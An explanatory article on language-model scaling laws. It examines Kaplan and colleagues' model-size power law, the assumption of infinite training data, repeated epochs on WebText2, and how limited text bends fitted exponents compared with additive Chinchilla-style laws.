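# Converged Loss, Model Size and the Infinite-Data Assumption in Language-Model Scaling Laws

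## What the model-size law says and what infinite data means

A language model is a neural network that reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers train it on large amounts of text, and larger models usually predict better. Scaling laws are formulas for how much better, which researchers obtain by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, gave the first widely used set for language models. One of its formulas relates a model's prediction error to the model's size alone, and applies only to models "trained to convergence on sufficiently large datasets".

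### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used had about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define at one position, in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The loss on a longer text is the average over its positions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Giving the correct token a probability of one half results in a loss of 0.69 nats, a probability of one in ten results in 2.3, and a probability of one results in zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and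 colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Kaplan and colleagues don't count embeddings (the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers), because the trend with size is cleaner without them. At each of many training steps, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, computes the loss and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss on this text is the training loss. Scaling laws describe test loss, the loss on text kept out of training, because a model can reach a low training loss partly by memorising that text.

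The program may also go through the same text more than once, and each full pass is called an epoch. If a corpus holds U unique tokens and the run makes R passes, the run processes T = R × U tokens. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, draw the same distinction but write D for the processed total. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, also use D for processed tokens, whereas Kaplan and colleagues use it for the size of the dataset. The two values of D are equal after one pass but differ by a factor of six after six passes, so comparing formulas across papers without accounting for the difference can lead to large errors.

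Repeating data risks overfitting, in which the model fits details peculiar to its training set and ends with a higher loss on unseen text than it would have with unlimited data. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports an extreme case from an epoch sweep, in which a model of 336 million parameters trained on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its loss on held-out text fell to 4.89 nats after about five epochs, then rose to 7.61 by the thirty-second. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so the result of this run could be reported as either the lowest-checkpoint loss of 4.89 or the final-checkpoint loss of 7.61. Early stopping, which means ending the run or taking the checkpoint where test loss is lowest, avoids the rise but adds no new text, so the 4.89 still reflects a shortage of data.

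### The power law, with and without a floor

Converged loss, written L(N), is the test loss that a model with N parameters reaches when training continues until the loss stops improving and data are no limit. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it with a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N, with α_N ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α_N log N_c − α_N log N, a straight line in log N with slope −α_N. This is why scaling-law papers plot loss against size on logarithmic axes. Equal distances on these axes represent equal ratios, so each doubling of N lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, which is set by the model-size exponent α_N. With α_N = 0.076, doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and a tenfold larger model has a loss about 16% lower. To halve the loss, N must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.076), roughly 9,100.

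The constant N_c is the model size at which the formula gives a loss of one nat. Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to it, because changing the tokenizer rescales every loss. This rescaling changes N_c but not the exponent. In *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2024) estimated the law's constants separately for each set-up. They found that the form of the law held throughout, but that its constants, including the exponent, varied considerably with the text, tokenizer, context length and model configuration.

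A pure power law cannot hold for ever, because it predicts a loss of zero for an infinitely large model. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect predictor would be unsure of many next words. Kaplan and colleagues accept this and expect their trends to level off, though they saw no sign of it at the sizes they trained. The usual repair is a floor:

L(N) = E + A / N^α

Here E is the irreducible loss, and A sets the scale of the part that more parameters can remove. On log-log axes, the total loss L now follows a curve that flattens, and only the excess, L − E, follows a straight line. The slope of the curve has magnitude α × (L − E) / L, which shrinks as L approaches E.

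Nobody knows the floor E in advance, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that an error in it can distort the estimate of the exponent. For example, Kaplan and colleagues' formula has an exponent of 0.076 and assumes a floor of zero. If the true floor were one nat, the losses that formula gives at 100 million and one billion parameters would imply an exponent of 0.124.

| Parameters | Loss, no floor, exponent 0.076 | Loss, floor of 1 nat, exponent 0.124 |
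|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| 10 trillion | 1.18 | 1.44 |

The two curves are identical at both fitted points and diverge beyond them, where the curve with the larger exponent gives the higher loss. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without its floor, and comparing 0.076 from one paper with 0.124 from another would be a mistake if only the second had fitted a floor.

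### Three limits inside "converged loss"

Su and colleagues explain that L(N) is the best test loss that an N-parameter model can reach with infinite training data, the best optimiser and settings, and long enough training. Any one of these three conditions can fail while the other two hold.

The law assumes infinite data. With too few unique tokens, a model's loss may end above L(N) even with an excellent optimiser and unlimited training.

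Training time also affects the measured loss. Kaplan and colleagues describe the loss of a run with ample data as L(N) plus a second term that falls as a power of the number of training steps, so every finite run ends somewhat above its converged loss. This gap is often deliberate. By their calculation, the best use of a fixed computing budget is to train a larger model and stop about 10% above the converged loss. Doubling the model size lowers the converged loss by only about half that much, so a sweep that mixes finished and unfinished runs can easily produce a slope that is a poor estimate of α_N.

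The quality of optimisation is harder to check, because no one can train with the ideal optimiser and compare, but the evidence for ordinary choices is fairly reassuring. Su and colleagues found that batch size, learning rate and its schedule changed how fast a model converged but not its final loss, provided the values were reasonable and there were enough steps and data. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found that results at convergence were largely independent of the learning-rate schedule. Zhao cautions that a larger model may optimise worse if nobody adjusts the training recipe to its size.

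When the points for large models lie above the line through the small ones, the bend has several possible causes. If it comes from the floor, neither more text nor more steps will remove it. If training was unfinished, the same model on the same kind of run will improve with more steps. If the text ran short, only more unique tokens will bring the loss down to L(N). If the model overfitted and the plot shows final checkpoints, early stopping will lower the point, perhaps by a great deal. These four cases look much alike on a plot of loss against size, and a fit to the bent curve gives an exponent in every case. This is an apparent exponent, the slope measured from actual runs over some range of N, and it may not equal the exponent with unlimited data.

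### Two meanings of infinite data

No corpus is infinite, so researchers who write "infinite data" always mean something weaker. They mean one of two things.

In one sense, data are infinite when the model shows no measurable overfitting. Kaplan and colleagues treated their full dataset of about 22 billion tokens as representative of an unlimited one because all but their largest models showed no sign of overfitting when trained on it. Su and colleagues explain why a finite corpus can be enough. A model with ten parameters has so little capacity that a billion tokens would train it as well as a trillion. Each model has some critical amount of text beyond which more makes no difference, and a corpus above that amount is "relatively" infinite for that model. The same corpus may be far too small for a bigger model, which is awkward for a law meant to apply as N varies.

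In the other sense, data are infinite when no token appears twice. Su and colleagues also adopt this working assumption, that their training process never reuses data. This is a property of the training run, so anyone can check it by counting, without judging whether a loss curve has begun to rise.

A run can meet the no-overfitting condition but break the no-reuse condition, as the original fit did. The default settings that Kaplan and colleagues list amount to about 131 billion processed tokens from a training set of about 22 billion, or nearly six epochs. Chai and Xiong found that, in their own models, a token in a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. After enough further passes, the average value of repeated tokens fell below half that of fresh ones. So even if test loss is still falling after several epochs, it can be higher than it would have been with fresh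 text.

Conversely, a large model that makes one pass over a modest corpus reuses no text, yet more text would plainly have helped it. It cannot show visible overfitting, because each batch was new to it when the program computed the training loss. This weakens the practical check that Su and colleagues propose, which is to infer that the data are relatively infinite if training loss and test loss do not diverge. In a single pass the two losses should stay close whatever the size of the corpus, so the check works only if text repeats or the run is already known to have converged. Even with repeated text, the gap between the losses is a rough guide. Kaplan and colleagues found that it greatly overstated the harm from limited text, which they measured by comparing a run on limited text with one on unlimited text. That comparison is the sound method, but it requires the second run.

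### Extending the line to models that do not exist

The exact exponent matters because people use scaling laws to predict results beyond the experiments they were fitted to. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, extrapolated their trends to about a trillion, and concluded that the formulas must break down by that point. Su and colleagues fitted their constants to models of 1 to 60 million parameters and used them to forecast the loss of a 33-billion-parameter model, some 550 times larger than the largest in the fit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses scaling laws for loss in a method it calls the Direct Approach. The method estimates how much training a model would need before a trained expert could no longer reliably tell its behaviour on a task from a human's, even over a long stretch. Epoch AI also has an interactive model that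 builds on this framework to forecast when AI with transformative effects might arrive.

Small errors in the slope become large errors in the forecast at these distances. Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast range in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs, and that uncertainty about the floor widens it further. The effect is even larger when estimating the model size needed to reach a target loss. With no floor, cutting the loss by a fifth takes a model about 19 times larger if the exponent is 0.076, and about 41 times larger if it is 0.06.

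The condition about data is also becoming harder to meet. Chai and Xiong note that the stock of public human-written text grows more slowly than the training sets that scaling laws recommend, so developers increasingly repeat the text they have. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberately scarce data, in which a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million on the same 200 million tokens, even after tuning the number of epochs and the learning rate for each size. A line through those two points would show loss rising with model size. Most forecasts rest on data that are less scarce than that but not infinite in both senses. How much does the fitted exponent depend on unlimited text, and how does the fit change as text runs short?

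## The original fit on WebText2

Kaplan and colleagues obtained the exponent of 0.076 by training models of many sizes on one corpus, WebText2, which they treated as effectively unlimited. They also trained models on small subsets of it and fitted a second formula that includes both model size and the amount of text. The two experiments give the earliest estimate of how far a shortage of text moves the loss away from the power law.

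### The corpus and the models

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the training data for GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. The data came from web pages behind Reddit links that had earned at least three karma, the site's approval points. This was an easy way to find pages that somebody had thought worth reading, and it produced 40 gigabytes of text. Kaplan and colleagues added links from the first ten months of 2018, which brought WebText2 to 96 gigabytes, or 22.9 billion tokens. They set aside 660 million tokens for testing, leaving about 22.2 billion for training.

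The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. That is a factor of about two million, which shrinks to about 3,800 when embeddings are included. In these transformers (the network design behind most language models), the parameter count N without embeddings is about 12 × layers × width², where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. The smallest model, with one layer of width 8, has 768 parameters by this formula, but its embedding tables add about 410,000. The largest, with 48 layers of width 1,600, has 1.47 billion, and embeddings add less than 6%. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces part of the later dispute over compute to the exclusion of embeddings.

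### Six passes over the same text

The standard run had a fixed length of 250,000 steps, with a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens at each step. The figure of nearly six passes comes from these settings:

- 512 × 1,024 = 524,288 tokens per step
- 524,288 × 250,000 ≈ 131 billion tokens processed (T)
- 131 billion ÷ 22.2 billion unique tokens (U) ≈ 5.9 passes (R)

These totals are calculated from the stated settings and apply to full-length runs on the whole corpus. The data behind the original law were therefore infinite only in the sense that the models showed no visible overfitting.

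OpenAI's researchers were a little more guarded a few months later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports 2.9 passes over WebText2 and describes sampling the better datasets two or three times as accepting "a small amount of overfitting". The two judgements are compatible, because GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in the scaling study. But they don't establish how much data a given model needs before overfitting becomes negligible, which the joint formula is meant to estimate.

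### A joint law for model size and text

With U for unique tokens, the formula is:

L(N, U) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / U ]^α_D

The bracket adds a size term, which shrinks as the model grows, to a data term, which shrinks as the training text grows. When one term is much larger than the other, shrinking the smaller one barely lowers the loss, so adding parameters helps little when the data term is much larger. The data exponent α_D is the power with which loss falls as text grows when model size is not a limit, and D_c sets the scale of the data term.

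Kaplan and colleagues chose this form to satisfy three principles, one of which is that changing the tokenizer should only rescale the loss. If every loss is multiplied by c, the formula still holds with N_c multiplied by c^(1/α_N) and D_c by c^(1/α_D).

Another principle concerns the loss when text or model size is unlimited. With unlimited text, the data term vanishes and the loss is (N_c/N)^α_N, the converged loss, while with an unlimited model the size term vanishes and the loss is (D_c/U)^α_D, the best that U tokens allow. This reflects an expectation that larger models always do better if training stops when test loss stops improving, though no model can reach the entropy of language from a fixed amount of text.

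The remaining principle is that the harm from finite text should shrink in whole-number powers of 1/U. Overfitting is a response to the random features of a particular sample, and sample variance shrinks in proportion to 1/U. The argument requires that this effect outweigh other sources of variation, such as finite batches and imperfect optimisation. Without empirical confirmation, Kaplan and colleagues wrote, "we would not be very confident of its applicability". They thought the best justification for the formula was that it fitted the data well.

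The choice of formula strongly affects how much text counts as "infinite". Under the joint law, once the extra loss from finite text is small, doubling the text halves it. If a formula instead added a size term to a data term with the same exponent of about 0.1, halving the extra loss would take over 800 times more text. The rival Chinchilla law of 2022 does add its terms, and *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) gives its data exponent as about 0.28, so halving the extra loss takes about 12 times more text. A corpus can therefore look practically infinite under one formula and far from it under another, even if both formulas fit the same measured losses closely.

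### Fitting the law on ever smaller subsets

To test the formula, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on subsets of WebText2, down to 1/1,024 of the corpus, or about 22 million tokens. They used 10% dropout, which sets a random tenth of the values inside the network to zero at each step to reduce overfitting. They stopped each run when test loss stopped falling and fitted the formula to the lowest test loss among each run's checkpoints. The fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³.

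For example, a model with one billion parameters has a size term of about 3,500. On the whole corpus, the data term is about 810 and the formula gives a loss of 2.37, compared with 2.32 for unlimited text. On 1/64 of the corpus, about 350 million tokens, the data term rises to about 52,000 and the loss to 3.08.

Crossing model sizes with amounts of text was a strength of the design, as Kricheli and colleagues show. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, the size term and the data term rise and fall together, so many combinations of constants fit the runs equally well but predict different losses for other combinations of size and text. A grid of sizes and subsets separates the two effects. The 2020 joint law also suffers much less from this problem than the Chinchilla law. Kricheli and colleagues calculate that its condition number, which measures how strongly noise in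 the data can inflate errors in the fitted constants, is more than 100,000 times lower. This is a reason to trust the constants more, but it can't show that the formula has the right shape.

The 2020 study also includes a fit of loss against data alone, from a single model shape (36 layers of width 1,280, or about 708 million parameters). It gave a data exponent of 0.095, somewhat below the joint fit's 0.103. A lower exponent is expected, because the data-only formula leaves out the size term even though the model is finite.

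The joint law failed on the smallest subset, where an epoch lasts only about 40 steps and Kaplan and colleagues observed very early overfitting. They suggested that such tiny datasets may be a different regime, and they acknowledged that they had not investigated small amounts of text thoroughly. The formula is therefore unreliable when text is very scarce, and its implications for nearly sufficient text rest on the larger subsets.

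### Where infinite data ends

To measure the harm from limited text, Kaplan and colleagues defined the quantity

δL(N, U) = L(N, U) / L(N, ∞) − 1

This is the fraction by which the loss on U tokens exceeds the loss with unlimited text. Substituting the joint law and dividing out the size term gives

δL = [ 1 + (N / N_c)^(α_N/α_D) × D_c / U ]^α_D − 1

N and U now appear only in the combination N^(α_N/α_D) / U. In the joint fit, α_N/α_D is 0.076/0.103, or 0.74, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to keep the same δL. When plotted against this combination, measured values of δL for different model sizes and data subsets fell close to a single curve, which is good evidence for the formula over the tested range.

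The rule for sufficient text comes from choosing a tolerable δL. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other chance elements of a run. A shortage of text smaller than this is hard to detect. If δL is 0.02, the bracket must equal 1.02^(1/0.103), or about 1.21, so the part after the 1 must be about 0.21. Solving for U gives about 5,200 × N^0.74, which matches their rounded rule:

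U ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74

| Parameters | Unique tokens under the rule | δL on the full WebText2 training set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.76 billion | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 4.2 billion | 0.4% |
| 1 billion | 23 billion | 2.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31 billion | 2.8% |

The boundary for WebText2 is therefore close to one billion parameters, and the largest models in the study exceeded it. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this and expected those models to overfit mildly. For a model the size of GPT-3, the rule gives about a trillion unique tokens, over three times the 300 billion that GPT-3 processed in total.

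The boundary of one billion parameters depends on the tolerance, though, which is slightly ambiguous. The constant of 5,000 follows only if 0.02 means 2% of the loss. If the spread between seeds was 0.02 nats, it was less than 1% of a typical loss for a large model. Matching that stricter tolerance would raise the constant to 12,000 or more and lower the boundary for WebText2 to roughly 250 million parameters.

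The rule also comes from a single training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues kept dropout at 10% throughout and did not tune it as the text or the model changed. They warned that better regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages a model from fitting accidents of its training set, could change their results quantitatively or qualitatively. *Pre-training under infinite compute* offers some support for this warning. It reports that, on fixed data, the best strength of weight decay (a steady pull of every parameter towards zero) was 30 times the usual value, and that with this setting the loss kept falling as models grew. If Kaplan and colleagues had tuned their recipe in 2020, they might have found the boundary at a larger model.

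### How a shortage of text shows itself

The evidence for treating the corpus as infinite was that nobody saw overfitting, so it matters how easily a mild data shortage could have been noticed. Kaplan and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on subsets of different sizes and plotted their training and test loss. The test loss typically matched that of a run on unrestricted text for a while, then diverged. By then, the gap between a model's training and test loss was already much larger than the gap between its test loss and that of the unrestricted run.

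The gap can also make a data shortage look smaller than it is. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters performed similarly on training and held-out text, and improved on both as size increased. They concluded that even the largest model still underfitted the original WebText. At WebText2's ratio of bytes to tokens, that corpus held about 9.5 billion tokens. For a converged model of 1.5 billion parameters, the joint law predicts a loss on that much text nearly 6% above the infinite-data limit. GPT-2 had not converged, so the 6% does not estimate its actual penalty. But similar losses on training and held-out text clearly don't establish that more text would be useless.

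The turn itself can come very late. Kaplan and colleagues derived a lower bound on the step at which test loss stops improving. They assumed that runs on limited and unlimited text follow nearly the same path until that step. With unlimited text, the distance from the converged loss at step S is about (S_c/S)^α_S, with S_c ≈ 2,100 and α_S ≈ 0.76. Setting this distance equal to the harm from limited text and solving for S gives

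S_stop ≳ S_c / [L(N, U) − L(N, ∞)]^(1/α_S)

If a severe shortage of text raises test loss by half a nat, the loss can stop improving after about 5,200 steps at the earliest. If the shortage raises it by a tenth of a nat, the earliest point is about 43,000 steps. Test loss actually stops improving later than these bounds, because it falls more slowly when text is limited.

The bound casts doubt on the claim that data was effectively infinite for the largest models on WebText2. The joint law gives a model of 1.5 billion parameters a penalty of about 0.06 nats, which means its test loss would start to rise at 81,000 steps or later. Those are idealised steps with a very large batch. Kaplan and colleagues report a critical batch of one to two million tokens for their largest models, so at the actual batch size each idealised step equals three to five real ones. The rise would therefore begin after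 roughly 240,000 to 390,000 real steps at the earliest, and the standard run ended at 250,000. By the study's own formulas, a model's loss could be nearly 3% worse for lack of text without test loss starting to rise before training ended.

Early stopping hides overfitting in a different way, by discarding whatever happens after the held-out loss starts to rise. The experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) did not use it, so that the damage from repeating text would show.

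### How firm the exponent is

Three fits in the 2020 study yield a model-size exponent. One uses model size alone on the full corpus, one is the joint fit with subsets, and one combines model size with the number of training steps.

| Fit | α_N | N_c | Converged loss at 10 million parameters | Converged loss at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 0.076 | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 3.37 | 2.38 |
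| Size and text | 0.076 | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Size and steps | 0.077 | 6.5 × 10¹³ | 3.35 | 2.35 |

The agreement is encouraging because the fits treat the limit on data differently. The fit on size alone assumes that WebText2 is infinite. The joint fit estimates the harm from limited text and removes it, and the exponent barely changes. Below 100 million parameters, δL is under half a percent, so a shortage of text could hardly change the slope. Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss of the same models on other text, including books, Wikipedia and general web pages, and found power laws with nearly the same exponent. A slope that depended on memorising WebText2 would probably have differed more on the other text.

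The three fits are not independent, since they come from the same corpus and recipe and presumably share many runs. They also agree less closely than their exponents suggest. N_c is more than a quarter lower in the joint fit, which lowers the converged loss by about 2.4% at every size, though Kaplan and colleagues describe the constants from that fit as very slightly different. Limited text cannot fully explain the shift, which is as large at 10 million parameters, where text was ample, as at one billion. Rounding of the published exponents may account for some of it. The difference in loss between the fits is about as large as the largest increase in loss from limited text that they are meant to detect.

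The fit on size alone also excludes runs at both ends of the range. Kaplan and colleagues left out single-layer models, because the trend has a visible lump between one layer and two, and the largest models that had not fully converged. The first exclusion probably removes the 768-parameter model, which would make the fitted range narrower than the stated one. The second matters more for the question of infinite data, because a shortage of text or an unfinished run would bend the line at the top of the range. Reassuringly, they report that including these models changes the constants only marginally, though they don't give the alternative values.

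Noise also limits how precisely the exponent can be measured. Besides the variation of 0.02 between seeds, Kaplan and colleagues saw differences of about 0.05 between runs of a small 3-million-parameter model, and advised averaging several runs before trusting any smaller difference. An error of 0.05 in the loss of a billion-parameter model changes the slope of a line between it and a 400,000-parameter model by about 0.003. Over only the last factor of ten in size, the same error changes the slope by about 0.009. The overall exponent is therefore fairly well determined, but the exponent near the top of the range is much less so, and a fall from 0.076 to 0.070 among the largest models could easily have gone unnoticed.

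The exponent 0.070 comes from a later fit in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which used results from the GPT-3 models, whose sizes extend much higher. With this exponent, halving the loss requires a model about 20,000 times larger, compared with about 9,100 times larger at 0.076. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of data, because the GPT-3 models were trained on a different mixture of text with a context twice as long. Henighan and colleagues also note that the largest models were not trained to convergence, so their departures from the trend may mean little.

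### The collision near a trillion parameters

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their law for loss as a function of compute contradicts their law for loss as a function of the amount of text when extended far enough.

In the WebText2 fits, when a compute budget C is divided optimally between a larger model and more training, model size N grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens processed grows only as C^0.26. A run cannot contain more unique tokens than it processes, so the number of unique tokens, U, can grow no faster than C^0.26. But the rule for sufficient text requires U to grow as N^0.74, which is C^0.54. With ten times the compute, the run processes 1.8 times as many tokens but needs 3.5 times as many unique ones. Compute-efficient training therefore eventually runs short of text, even if no token repeats.

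The laws also conflict on loss. Under the compute law, loss falls as C^−0.050. But no model can do better on U tokens than (D_c/U)^0.095, and if U grows as C^0.26, this bound falls only as about C^−0.025. The compute law's loss starts above the bound but falls faster, so it must eventually cross below it and predict a loss lower than any model could reach on that much text. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that this happens at about 10⁴ petaflop-days of compute (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations), 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, with an uncertainty of ten times in either direction.

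Even that range may be optimistic. Putting the published, rounded constants back into the formulas moves the crossing to about 10⁵ petaflop-days and 6 trillion parameters. Replacing the data constants with those from the joint fit moves it to about 70 trillion parameters. The crossing shifts this much because the two lines are nearly parallel, so small changes in slope move it a long way. The arithmetic implies that the trends must break down somewhere, but the fits do not determine where. This also weakens Kaplan and colleagues' conjecture, based on the crossing, that 1.7 nats might be a rough estimate of the entropy of text, and so of the floor E.

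Henighan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, proposed an explanation for why the compute law fell so steeply. They compared the loss during training with the best loss attainable on the same number of tokens, and found that larger models came closer to that bound in their first pass. Small models learn inefficiently from each token and need several passes to learn what they can from the text. As models grow, they learn nearly everything they can in a single pass, and further passes stop helping. On this account, larger models were making up for poor optimisation, and that gain must run out.

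The blog post *the scaling inconsistency* connects this to the recipe of stopping about 10% above the converged loss. The recipe works while a model is still far from converged after its first pass. Once a model finishes that pass within 10% of its converged loss, there is no earlier stopping point to choose, and more steps are useful only with more text. If so, the six passes in the original runs partly compensated for how slowly small models learned from each token, and a repeated token would help a larger model less than it helped the models that determined the exponent. Henighan and colleagues made their case mainly on small images and only approximately for language. They called the explanation a plausible hypothesis and did not test it.

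## What a fixed dataset does to the fitted slope

In a fixed-data sweep, a researcher trains models of many sizes on the same U unique tokens and measures how steeply loss falls with size. The joint law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to subsets of WebText2 gives an exact expression for that slope, which is always shallower than α_N and gets shallower as the models grow.

### The slope under the joint law

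Call the size term u and the data term v:

u = (N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D), v = D_c / U, L = (u + v)^α_D

If N rises by 1%, u falls by about α_N/α_D percent, or 0.74%. The data term v does not move, so the sum u + v falls by only a fraction u/(u + v) of that. Raising the sum to the power α_D multiplies the percentage change by α_D, which cancels the α_D in the denominator. The slope at any given model size is therefore

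apparent exponent = α_N × u / (u + v)

Adding parameters shrinks only the size term. While that term makes up nearly all of the sum, the loss falls almost as fast as it would with unlimited text. But as N grows, the size term becomes a smaller share of the sum, so each further increase lowers the loss by less. The slope approaches zero and the loss approaches (D_c/U)^α_D.

The slope falls to half of α_N at the model size where u equals v. In the joint fit, that size is about 7 billion parameters for 22 billion tokens and about 14 million for 220 million tokens, so 100 times less text makes it about 500 times smaller.

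### Two corpora worked through

The table uses the same constants (α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³, D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³). The larger corpus is roughly all of WebText2, and the smaller is a hundredth that size.

| Parameters | Slope, 22 billion tokens | Slope, 220 million tokens | Loss, unlimited text | Loss, 22 billion tokens | Loss, 220 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.076 | 0.067 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.97 |
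| 10 million | 0.075 | 0.043 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.49 |
| 100 million | 0.073 | 0.014 | 2.76 | 2.77 | 3.28 |
| 1 billion | 0.062 | 0.003 | 2.32 | 2.37 | 3.22 |
| 10 billion | 0.033 | 0.0006 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 3.21 |

On 220 million tokens, a model of 100 million parameters is within 0.07 nats of the best loss that any size can reach. This part of the table does not extrapolate, since Kaplan and colleagues trained on subsets ten times smaller. Their plots show the same pattern, with loss following a straight line in N on large subsets but no longer improving as N grows on smaller ones. The last row does extrapolate beyond their largest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

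Most published exponents come from fitting one straight line to the whole sweep. A line fitted from one million to one billion parameters has a slope of 0.073 on the larger corpus and 0.030 on the smaller. The slope on the larger corpus is so close to 0.076 that ordinary noise between runs could hide the difference, even though the local slope has fallen by almost a fifth at the top of the range. The slope on the smaller corpus is far from the local slope at almost every model size, because the local slope falls from 0.067 to 0.003.

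The loss itself gives little warning of this. If δL is the fraction by which limited text raises the loss, the joint law gives

apparent exponent = α_N / (1 + δL)^(1/α_D)

Because the power 1/α_D is nearly 10, a small increase in loss causes a much larger proportional drop in slope. When δL is 2%, the tolerance behind the rule U ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74, the slope is 0.063, about 17% below α_N. Even if a corpus satisfies that rule for every model in a sweep, the line can therefore still flatten noticeably at the largest model sizes.

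### Forecasting past the bend

For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens, the infinite-data line gives a loss of 1.95, whereas the joint law gives 2.12. The infinite-data forecast is 0.17 nats too low, and the model would do only as well as one with 3.3 billion parameters trained on unlimited text. At 100 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the gap is 0.39 nats.

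Using the apparent exponent only partly corrects the forecast. Extending the line through the one-million and one-billion-parameter points on the same corpus predicts a loss of 2.00 at 10 billion parameters, which is still 0.12 too low. The slope partly reflects small models, which had ample text, but the 10-billion-parameter model does not have enough. Adding more small models to the sweep would make the fit look better but the forecast slightly worse.

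### The same sweep under an additive law

The Chinchilla law of 2022 adds its terms without an outer power:

L(N, U) = E + A / N^α + B / U^β

When U is fixed, the last term is a constant, so the loss in the sweep follows E_U + A/N^α, where the floor is E_U = E + B/U^β. The exponent α is the same for every corpus, and a smaller U raises the loss by the same amount at every N.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted this law to the original Chinchilla measurements and obtained E = 1.82, A = 478, α = 0.347, B = 2,144 and β = 0.367. The next table uses these constants. Its losses are not comparable with those in the first table, because the models, the text and the method of counting parameters all differ.

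| Unique tokens | Floor E_U | Loss at 100 million parameters | Loss at 10 billion parameters | Slope of a pure power law through both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.82 | 2.61 | 1.98 | 0.060 |
| 22 billion | 2.16 | 2.95 | 2.32 | 0.053 |
| 220 million | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.83 | 0.033 |

A fit with a free floor would return an exponent of 0.347 in all three rows. A pure power law returns a far smaller exponent even with unlimited text, because E alone bends the curve, and scarce text lowers the exponent further. Barkeshli and colleagues give an example using six models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error almost ten times larger. They expect that the exponent of 0.07 reported by Henighan and colleagues is too low for the same reason, since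 that fit also had no floor.

Fitting a floor corrects for limited data only if the additive law is true. Suppose we fit a curve of the form floor + A/N^α to the losses the joint law predicts at 10 million, 100 million and one billion parameters. With unlimited text, the fit correctly gives an exponent of 0.076 and a floor of zero. With 22 billion tokens, the exponent rises to 0.108 and the floor to 0.93, although the joint law has no entropy floor. With 220 million tokens, they rise to 0.58 and 3.20. If the joint law is right, a pure power law underestimates the infinite-data exponent, while a curve with a free floor overestimates it, by a factor of more than seven at 220 million tokens.

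### Does the benefit of size depend on the text?

Experiments can distinguish the two laws. Under the additive law, increasing a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.20 nats regardless of corpus size. Under the joint law, the same increase lowers it by 0.37 nats with unlimited text, 0.25 nats with 22 billion tokens and 0.01 nats with 220 million tokens.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, ran essentially this test on Farseer, a public grid of 404 training runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and one to 512 billion tokens. It used the measured losses to estimate the mixed derivative, which is the rate at which the benefit of extra parameters changes as the training text grows. Any additive law makes this exactly zero. The estimates were non-zero across the grid and mostly negative, so extra parameters usually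 reduced the loss more when there was more training text.

They then proposed a law that includes the additive one as a special case:

L = (A / N^α + B / T^β)^k + E

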